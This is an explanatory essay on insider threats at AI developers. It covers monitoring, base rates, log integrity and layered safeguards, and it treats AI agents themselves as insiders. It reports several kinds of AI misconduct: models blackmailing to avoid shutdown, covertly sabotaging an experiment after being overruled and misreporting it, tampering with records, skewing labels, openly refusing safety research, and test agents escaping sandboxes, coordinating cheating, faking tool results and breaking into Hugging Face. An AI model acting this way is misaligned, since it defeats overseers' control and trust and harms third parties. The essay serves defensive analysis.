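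California's law covers altering, copying and misusing a model more directly than any of the voluntary frameworks. It requires developers to describe how they prevent unauthorised "modification or transfer" of unreleased weights and to address internal use. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer with weak controls could comply by describing them honestly and following its description.

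The reporting rule also has a gap, because a developer has to report the theft or alteration of its weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If an employee secretly copied the weights and nobody had yet been hurt, this part of the law would not require the company to tell the state.

### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Published frameworks describe what a company intends to do, which may differ from what its employees see. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the company's agents escaped their tests. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring or securing its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the story as carried by The Straits Times. Executives told them that the tests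 had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The journalists saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than someone's memory of a meeting.

In a Reuters investigation that followed in November, five people said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. NDTV reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it.

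This access violates least privilege and would suit an insider like Ding. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing models. They said employees often modified these tools and that some changes had no security review, whereas at xAI somebody bypassed a review that existed.

OpenAI disputes that it has neglected security. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models. The company now reviews its internal tools regularly and says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive had taken charge of securing its systems, and one of them said the executive had moved a quarter of its production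 engineers to security work in August.

Most of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and former employees may have grievances or out-of-date information. But other evidence supports part of what they said. The security company Hacktron AI says that in July three of its researchers took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model, and reached the shared code store. Hacktron benefits from the publicity, but OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. Like the Twitter attackers, the researchers were outsiders who gained the same access as the employees whose accounts they took over.

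The problem isn't unique to OpenAI. In late October another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and read staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records. On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would join its own staff in testing its defences. Outside testers can find weaknesses that a published framework doesn't mention, but such a test mostly shows how far an outsider can get. OpenAI would have to give some testers an engineer's account to learn what a dishonest engineer could do.

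## Can monitoring find a trusted user who misuses access?

An engineer allowed to open the weights, or a buyer allowed to read the price list, can satisfy every access control and then misuse what she gets. The main remaining way to catch her is monitoring, which means recording what people do and checking the records for signs of harm. Unlike a filter, a monitor can decide after the model answers, and it can use the facts about identity and history that changed the odds so much in the example of the two buyers. It can also consider the order of events.

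Suppose that on Monday a buyer at the invented firm asks the assistant for every supplier's prices. On Tuesday she has the assistant put them in a spreadsheet, and on Thursday she emails a spreadsheet to a private address. Each step could be innocent, but the sequence is more suspicious than any single step. If she resigns the following week, a monitor can review all three steps again.

### Monitoring after the answer

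Anthropic backs up its real-time filters with offline monitoring, which checks past exchanges more slowly but more accurately. It can't stop an answer the customer already has, but Anthropic uses the results to estimate how often people get past the filters, find new jailbreaks and measure false alarms.

These uses all concern the kinds of content the filters are meant to block. A monitor for that content might catch a vetted biologist who asked for help with a weapon, but it isn't designed to flag a buyer who was copying prices. Anthropic's report gives no detection rate for offline monitoring, and the company can search only what its retention and privacy rules allow it to keep.

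To protect its own systems, Anthropic collects security events in one place, where software analyses them and raises alerts about unusual activity. It also uses honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so they should produce few false alarms. But if an AI assistant searches every shared drive for its users, an honest question about prices might lead it to open a fake price list and set off a false alarm.

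### Unusual compared with what?

Much of the theory comes from research on detecting intruders in computer networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two basic approaches. Signature detection looks for patterns already defined as bad. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user or computer and flags departures from it. Anomaly detection is more promising for insiders, because many abuses of legitimate access are hard to define with a rule.

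A simple anomaly detector measures how far someone has moved from her own average:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the number of price files a buyer opened this week, *m* is her weekly average, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much her weekly count varies. If she averages 10 files with a standard deviation of 3, a week with 22 files gives a *z* of 4.

Suppose the detector flags anyone whose weekly total is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. If weekly totals followed a bell curve, it would flag about one honest employee in 740, or seven people a week at the firm. Real work is less regular. A buyer may open almost nothing in August and hundreds of files before a big tender, so the number of false alarms would probably be higher.

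Tracking more measures of behavior can produce more false alarms. If the detector tracked 20 unrelated measures, such as log-in times and emails sent, and flagged anyone who scored above 3 on any of them, the number of people wrongly flagged each week would rise from seven to about 133.

Anomaly detection should work best against a thief who uses someone else's account, because the thief's habits differ from the owner's. A dishonest buyer uses her own account, so the detector compares her with her own past activity. If she has copied prices since her first month, the copying is part of her baseline. Axelsson also notes that an attacker may train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Comparing her with other buyers would help, unless she is the only person who does her job.

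### Nine real alarms among 509

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines *N* requests, of which a share *b* are harmful (the base rate). If it catches a share *D* of the harmful ones, it raises *bDN* true alarms. If it wrongly flags a share *F* of the harmless ones, it also raises (1 − *b*)*FN* false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms removes *N*:

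share of alarms that are real = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by *D* and *F* while ignoring *b*. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate was 20 in a million. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records and only one in 100,000 harmless ones, just about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. With one false flag per 1,000 harmless records, that share would fall to about 2 per cent.

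At the invented firm, a monitor that catches nine of the day's ten harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 500 false alarms a day. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, the firm would need ten or eleven people investigating alarms full time.

The proportion improves a little if the monitor assesses people rather than single requests. With two insiders among 5,000 staff and the same error rates, it would on average flag 1.8 insiders and 50 honest employees, so about 3.5 per cent of those flagged would be insiders. To get this result, the monitor has to assess each person's requests together and produce a single result for that person. Counting everyone who had a request flagged would not work, because the average employee sends ten requests a day. With a 1 per cent error rate on each request, nearly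 one honest employee in ten would have at least one flagged each day.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He judged from research on power stations and factories that most operators would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. The guards at Y-12 had largely stopped checking alarms, which fits that judgement.

A lack of alarms can also mislead. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.98 per cent of the firm's requests correctly, because that share is harmless.

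### What reduces the false alarms?

The table applies the same formula to different monitors at the firm.

| Monitor | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 5 | 64% |
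| Two independent monitors (90% and 1% each), both must flag | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
| The same two, but the second repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |

Axelsson's main conclusion was that cutting the false-positive rate greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. Catching the last tenth of the harmful requests barely changes that share.

Lowering a monitor's false-positive rate usually makes it miss more harmful requests, but a firm can often accept that with insiders, because they tend to act more than once. Suppose such a monitor caught half of the harmful requests and a dishonest employee sent five a day. If the monitor's misses were independent, the employee would have a one in 32 chance of getting through a day unnoticed. Axelsson acknowledged that his scenario, in which an intrusion touches only ten records, fits brief attacks better than long-term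 misuse of an account.

The last row shows how much less a second signal helps when it makes some of the same mistakes as the first. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as successful detections. This analysis would show which signals make the same mistakes.

### Tests on simulated employees

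Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. The largest test, done for DARPA, the US military's research agency, evaluated signature-based detectors. The best of them nearly met his requirement, but detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. In his scenario, the weaker systems would have raised between ten and 1,000 alarms for each real one.

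These results are more than 25 years old, and DARPA's attackers tried to disable the network or take control of workstations, which a dishonest buyer has no need to do. But one of Axelsson's doubts still matters. The evaluation used simulated background traffic that apparently did not change between training and testing. A detector with a very narrow definition of normal activity would do well in such a test and then raise many false alarms in a real office.

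Companies rarely publish logs of their own staff, so research on insiders often uses data that CERT generated by simulating log-ins, emails, web visits and file copies at a fictional company, where a few employees act out scripted crimes. The advantage of a simulation is that researchers know exactly who is guilty, whereas at a real company some of the people labelled honest may be insiders whom nobody has caught. But a detector that finds CERT's scripted insiders may have learned only how the scripts differ from the rest of the simulation.

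The base rates also vary a great deal between versions of the data. One widely used version has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other employees, 87 per cent of the people it flagged would be insiders. With the same monitor, the figure would be 3.5 per cent at the invented firm and about 10 per cent in a later version of the data, which has five insiders among 4,000 employees.

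Some researchers now use language models to read the logs. Audit-LLM, a 2024 system, divides this work among several models, and most of its testing used CERT's data. A language model could in principle judge whether an email makes sense for someone's job, which simple statistics can't do. CERT's data are a poor test of this because in commonly used versions the text of an email is a list of keywords. CERT has also published descriptions of the scripted crimes, so they may be in a model's training data.

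### Searches that could pass for work

Suspicious queries can look ordinary, as in the case of the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026. According to the criminal complaint, as described in Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), he asked an internal tool where the company's leaders met and where they received outside partners. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he allegedly also asked about building addresses, room capacities and calendars. Prosecutors later described queries about meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, citing Fortune.

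Someone arranging a visit could ask all of these questions. The complaint also describes questions about making a hidden recorder, which would have been much stronger evidence. But prosecutors say these came from a chatbot account associated with his wife, so monitoring only the staff tool's log would have missed them.

In the public accounts, a recording device, rather than the searches, first alerted OpenAI. Its security team found the device behind a conference room television on 30 September, and the company says it then used its own models to identify the person who had planted it. A camera installed after the discovery allegedly recorded him checking behind the television.

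Logs that are too weak to raise an alarm can still help identify a culprit once a recording device has been found. Suppose that 100 of the invented firm's 5,000 employees ask about executive meeting rooms in a month. That list is useless as an alarm, because in most months nobody on it has done anything wrong. But if the firm finds a recorder in one of the rooms and security cameras show 50 people near it, investigators can compare the two lists. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, only about one innocent person should appear on both.

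The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the only charge concerns the recording device. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported that a judge kept him in custody in October as a flight risk. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond.

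At that hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade secrets on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. An engineer may have good reasons for having trade secrets on a computer, and one of the defendant's lawyers expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

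### Eighteen months before the first question

Monitoring may detect misuse too late. According to his indictment, former Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 files over a year, an average of about ten a week, though he may have copied them in batches. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that Google noticed when he transferred another batch while he was in China. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Former Google engineer stole confidential AI information for Chinese company, feds say* (2024), Google questioned him on 8 December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload.

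Ding spent part of this time in China, but Google's entry records did not reveal his absence because a colleague helped him make it appear that he was still coming to the office. A monitor that combines several signals is weaker than it looks if an insider can falsify one of them.

When investigators questioned Ding, he told them he had uploaded the files as examples of his work and wasn't planning to leave. Less than a week later, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Société Générale's staff had similarly accepted Kerviel's explanations for the alerts he triggered. The person who triggers an alert often knows the most about the activity, so investigators need evidence that the suspect didn't supply.

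False alarms also delay investigations. If the invented firm's monitor raised 509 alarms a day and its staff could investigate 100, more than 8,000 would be waiting after 20 working days. Staff who investigated them in order would reach the alarms from the 20th day about four months later.

### Records that disappear

All of this depends on the log being complete. Jing tested a system for checking an agent's actions and found that the log could lose records without warning when several processes wrote to it at once, even though nobody was attacking it. The log lost 9.66 per cent of the records with two simultaneous writers, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. It was complete when the tests ran one after another.

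Losing even a small share of log records can ruin an investigation that depends on a sequence of events. Suppose an investigator needs three records to show that someone searched for a file, opened it and sent it. If the log loses each record independently at the eight-writer rate, all three survive only about a third of the time, compared with about three quarters of the time at the two-writer rate. Real losses may instead come in bursts, at the busiest moments.

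Jing fixed the fault by letting only one process write at a time and making sure each record reached the disk. Losses fell to zero in repeated tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. He also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so an operator would have to count them separately to learn that anything was missing. Numbering each writer's records would also reveal gaps.

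An insider may also remove records on purpose. Jing's design assumes that the agent can't write to the log, which is reasonable for an agent in a sandbox but not for the administrator who maintains the machine. A common defence is a hash chain, in which each record includes a short code computed from the record before it. If someone changes an old record, the code computed from it no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

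An administrator who controls the whole log could hide a change by recomputing every later code in the hash chain. The firm can prevent this by sending the latest code every few minutes to a system that a different team runs. Sending a copy of the records as well would let the firm recover deleted ones. Neither measure can restore a record that the software never wrote, and the hash chain would show no break where that record was missing.

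### Honest employees under surveillance

A log of questions to an AI assistant may reveal an employee's illness, job search or complaint about a manager. Monitoring for insiders means searching the whole log, though nearly everyone in it is innocent. If the firm ran its person-level monitor every week, and each run had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging any given honest employee, about 2,000 honest employees would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the monitor would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who work odd hours or have unusual jobs.

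The law may limit how a firm monitors its staff. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring would go. Telling staff what the firm monitors may deter some from stealing, but a determined thief also learns what to avoid.

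Deleting old records protects privacy but hinders slow investigations. Ding made the last upload listed in the indictment about seven months before Google questioned him. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of any of the uploads by then.

A firm can make monitoring less intrusive without deleting all its records. Software could score accounts under code names, and an investigator would need a second person's approval to learn who owns an account. The firm should also log every search its investigators make, since Robert Hanssen used the FBI's database to check whether anyone suspected him.

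## Can the AI agent itself be the insider?

When a firm uses AI agents, its logs contain actions that no employee asked for. An agent may keep working for hours after a single request, using access that the firm gave it. If one of those actions does harm, and nobody planted an instruction or stole a password, there may be no guilty person. Several researchers argue that security staff should then treat the agent itself as the insider.

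### The argument for calling it an insider

Pistillo and colleagues apply their two-element test to AI models. Models already have authorised access to important systems. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have taken actions that could do damage, including leaks, blackmail, sabotage and attempts to copy their own weights. An agent's mistakes would also count, as an employee's do.

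The memorandum calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff, but adds that it may be higher because agencies designed their insider programmes for people. It recommends testing each model under attack in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would still prevent harm if testing and monitoring missed something. It also concedes that a model that behaves badly in a hostile test won't necessarily do so in use.

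Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reach a similar conclusion by studying human insiders. Martin used to run the British government's agency for protective security, and Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Human insiders differ in how deliberate and how covert they are, whether an outsider directs them, when they turn, and how much they can access. Martin and Mercer think all these differences apply to AI. For example, employees tend to collect access rights over the years, and an agent might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise. An agent in Jing's test did something close to this when it asked for more access after the sandbox blocked it.

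The real cases Martin and Mercer cite are weaker than their reasoning. In one, a robot led twelve others out of a showroom in China, and in another, a model traded on an illicit tip in a simulation. Martin and Mercer admit that such cases can be explained without any intention to deceive. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their shorter commentary for RUSI, is bolder and predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones.

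Some later work defines the threat by the absence of a human culprit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against people's wishes because of what it learned in training, with no outside adversary. It claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests. A real misaligned agent might also misbehave in tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had misbehaved in training two months earlier.

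### Where the comparison breaks down

Employers vet job applicants by checking their identity, criminal record and debts, but none of these checks works on a model. Martin and Mercer suggest rough substitutes, such as the documents that developers publish about a model's training and test results, or a public register of models' past wrongdoing. Developers can also test a model in thousands of invented situations before giving it any access, which no employer can do with an applicant. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real situations.

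Pay and the threat of prison have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent. Martin and Mercer direct deterrence at outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI system, and they note that nobody has settled who should answer for what the system does. Training is the closest equivalent to reward and punishment, but it can reward the wrong conduct. OpenAI found that one of the training runs that produced the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack had reinforced elaborate cheating.

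At the invented firm, two of the 5,000 employees are dishonest, and their dishonesty is little evidence about anyone else's. If all 5,000 use agents that run on one model, every agent has any flaw in that model, though the flaw may show only in rare circumstances. The nuclear security experts whom Bunn and Sagan cite didn't consider a group of insiders a highly credible threat, but with copies of one model, a group is at least as plausible as a single insider.

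An AI insider is in some ways easier to defend against than a human one. A company can in principle switch off every copy of a model at once, whereas the army took years to do anything about Nidal Hasan, and San Francisco couldn't easily take its network back from Terry Childs. The company can also record each command an agent runs and often its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. No employer has such a record of an employee's thinking. Martin and Mercer caution that this text may not show how the model reached its answer, though they add that people's explanations of their own decisions have the same defect.

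### Experiments in invented workplaces

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas while working as agents. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model acted as an agent it fell back on patterns from its pretraining text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

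The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut its average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values cut the rate to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, had a similar effect.

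A good score on these tests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after Anthropic trained it on scenarios that resembled the test. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The Y-12 guards' high scores in mock attacks were misleading for a similar reason.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in new situations. In one, the agent works at an AI company and objects to an experiment that it believes will stop a model from saying that it withdraws consent, but its manager overrules it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so that it had no effect, reported that everything had gone to plan, and admitted the change only when questioned directly.

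The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly, but each blocked or altered the experiment without permission, and told the team so, in between 2 and 13 runs. A security officer would still count this open interference as misuse of access, but colleagues can undo it the same day.

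These numbers are not estimates of what happens in real offices, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while trying it on particular models. They also warn against ranking models by the results. The samples are small, so a model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently elsewhere.

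In a second scenario, the human is dishonest. A founder who is closing his company asks the agent on his laptop to tidy away the record of a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records that could incriminate him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another run, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn his investors after he had told it to stop. A firm that gives an agent broad access therefore has to consider that the agent may help a dishonest employee, or leak information about an employee it believes, rightly or wrongly, to be dishonest.

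Models that check other models can misuse their position too. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether the AI had followed instructions. The correct label was always "no". When told that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the consequence was reversed, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. Clearer labelling rules cut the original figure to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to defend. Martin and Mercer's suggestion that companies use models from different vendors to check one another looks sensible given this result.

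In a British government test, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no sabotage, though two of the Claude models often openly refused to help. With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3 per cent of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 17.1 per cent for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

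### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much stronger evidence, because the agents broke into real systems. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, where it could run code and install software packages through a service on OpenAI's network.

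OpenAI (2026) explains that it deliberately used models with fewer cyber refusals, and ran them without the filters that guard its products, to measure the most they could do. The runs also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its customers' agents. OpenAI used software to scan models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct on many other internal runs, but not on these.

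The agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for help with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates in the table.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents during training | Nothing yet |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw this and some of the messages |
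| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, without grasping that agents had been using it to communicate |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back online | The tests had resumed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 16 July | Were still attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in, but OpenAI had not connected it with its tests |
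| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which made the connection the next day |

The alert came 68 days after the first note and about seven weeks after a team inside OpenAI had seen agents online. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The failure resembles the Hasan case, in which each office had part of the information. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

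The rebuilding of the service in July also shows the limits of revoking access. OpenAI cancelled the agents' credentials and unknowingly wiped their message board, but it kept running the same model on the same kind of task, and the agents soon had a new board. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype, only after tracing the attack.

### Twelve hundred agents

The most detailed account of the agents' conduct is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of Anthropic's security standard, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the period they studied (7 to 13 July) and supplied about 1,300 transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

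In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to disguise the cheating, because they had read a description of the benchmark and wrongly expected its scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

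Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents behaved differently from one another, though most ran on the same model. Some read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning, and left. At least one took destructive action to stop others from copying private data. Another hesitated because the attack on Hugging Face seemed outside its task, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The callers in the 2020 Twitter attack similarly relied on people accepting an instruction from someone with no authority to give it.

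The records were not fully reliable, because agents had deliberately faked tool results in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. Greenblatt reports that the fakes were easy to spot and that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But investigators can't assume that either will be true of a future agent that has a reason to hide something.

### What could a filter have read?

No user asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The agents' instructions were ExploitGym questions, which do ask for working attacks on software, so OpenAI's usual filters might well have blocked them. Blocking them would have prevented the break-in, but only by stopping the test. A filter that let the questions through could not have used them to distinguish the 700 agents that joined the attack from the 500 that didn't, because both groups received the same kind of request. It also could not have told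 from a question's text that the question had no solution.

The agents' later decisions depended on text that no user wrote. A filter that checked everything an agent reads would have processed the message "GO", which is harmless on its own. In Lynch and colleagues' first scenario, there would have been even less for a filter to flag, because the staff wanted only an approved experiment and an honest summary.

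Checks on agents' actions have more to inspect. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on some of the transcripts afterwards and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. In a separate test, giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made it over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it.

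### A misaligned insider or badly isolated software?

On one reading, the agents were software that pursued a narrow goal in a poorly isolated environment. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's first statement similarly called the models "hyperfocused" on the test. There is no sign that they had any goal at Hugging Face beyond getting help with the test, and better isolation would have stopped them whatever their goals were.

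The chains of thought that OpenAI published a month later suggest that the agents could have known their actions were unauthorized. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. OpenAI now attributes the incident to misalignment as well as to missing safeguards. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot".

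The definitions of an insider don't depend on motive, so they apply under either reading. OpenAI had given the agents a sandbox and a way to install software, and the agents were insiders there because they used both in ways OpenAI had not approved. Hugging Face had given them no such access, so there they were in-perimeter attackers using other people's credentials. Hugging Face's staff and software detected them.

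What a company should fix depends on the cause. If the problem was weak isolation, stronger sandboxes should be enough, and agents could safely do ordinary work with ordinary access. If it was also misalignment, sandboxes won't protect a firm whose agents need its email and files to be useful. OpenAI is working on both by building more isolated sandboxes and training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the agents involved unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

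## Do more layers help against someone already inside?

OpenAI's plan to combine stronger sandboxes with better training is a form of defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that no single safeguard is reliable enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it the "Swiss cheese model" and suggests using overlapping, independent layers. Independence is hard to achieve, and an insider may hold the one account that several layers depend on.

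### One attack in 10,000

Suppose the invented firm has four safeguards: an input filter, an output filter, a colleague who must approve risky actions, and a log review soon enough to undo any damage. Each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, then out of 10,000 attacks the first lets through 1,000, the second 100, the third ten and the fourth one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule of multiplying the miss rates.

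Multiplying works only if an attack that beats the first layer is no more likely than any other to beat the second. The rule that always holds uses a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks when tested alone, the share that passes both depends on how much their misses overlap. If the second layer misses 10 per cent of the attacks that the first missed, 1 per cent of all attacks pass both. If it misses half of them, 5 per cent do.

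Researchers also express this as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1 per cent when ρ is 0, 5.5 per cent when it is 0.5, and 10 per cent when it is 1. The second layer therefore helps unless ρ is 1. *CivicShield* (2026), a multi-layer design for protecting government chatbots, estimates that about 8 per cent of attacks would pass if the correlation were 0.7, compared with more than 90 per cent for a single layer.

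### Shared causes of failure

Layers often fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as one login, one administrator or one set of training data.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates a shared cause from the barriers' own failures. If *q*ₛ is the chance that a shared cause defeats both barriers, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their chances of failing otherwise, then:

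P(both fail) = *q*ₛ + (1 − *q*ₛ)*q*₁*q*₂

The same reasoning applies to the firm's four safeguards. Suppose that in 1 per cent of attacks the attacker controls an administrator account that can disable all of them. The share of attacks that succeeds is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 per cent, a hundred times the original estimate. Even if each safeguard missed only 1 per cent of attacks, this figure would barely change, because nearly all the risk comes from the account.

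*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those where one failure causes the next and those that share an outside cause. If a thief uses a stolen login to give herself approval rights, the first failure causes the second, and separate accounts would help. Two filters that miss the same attack because of a gap in their training data share an outside cause, and fixing that would need different data.

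### Why separately built layers still fail together

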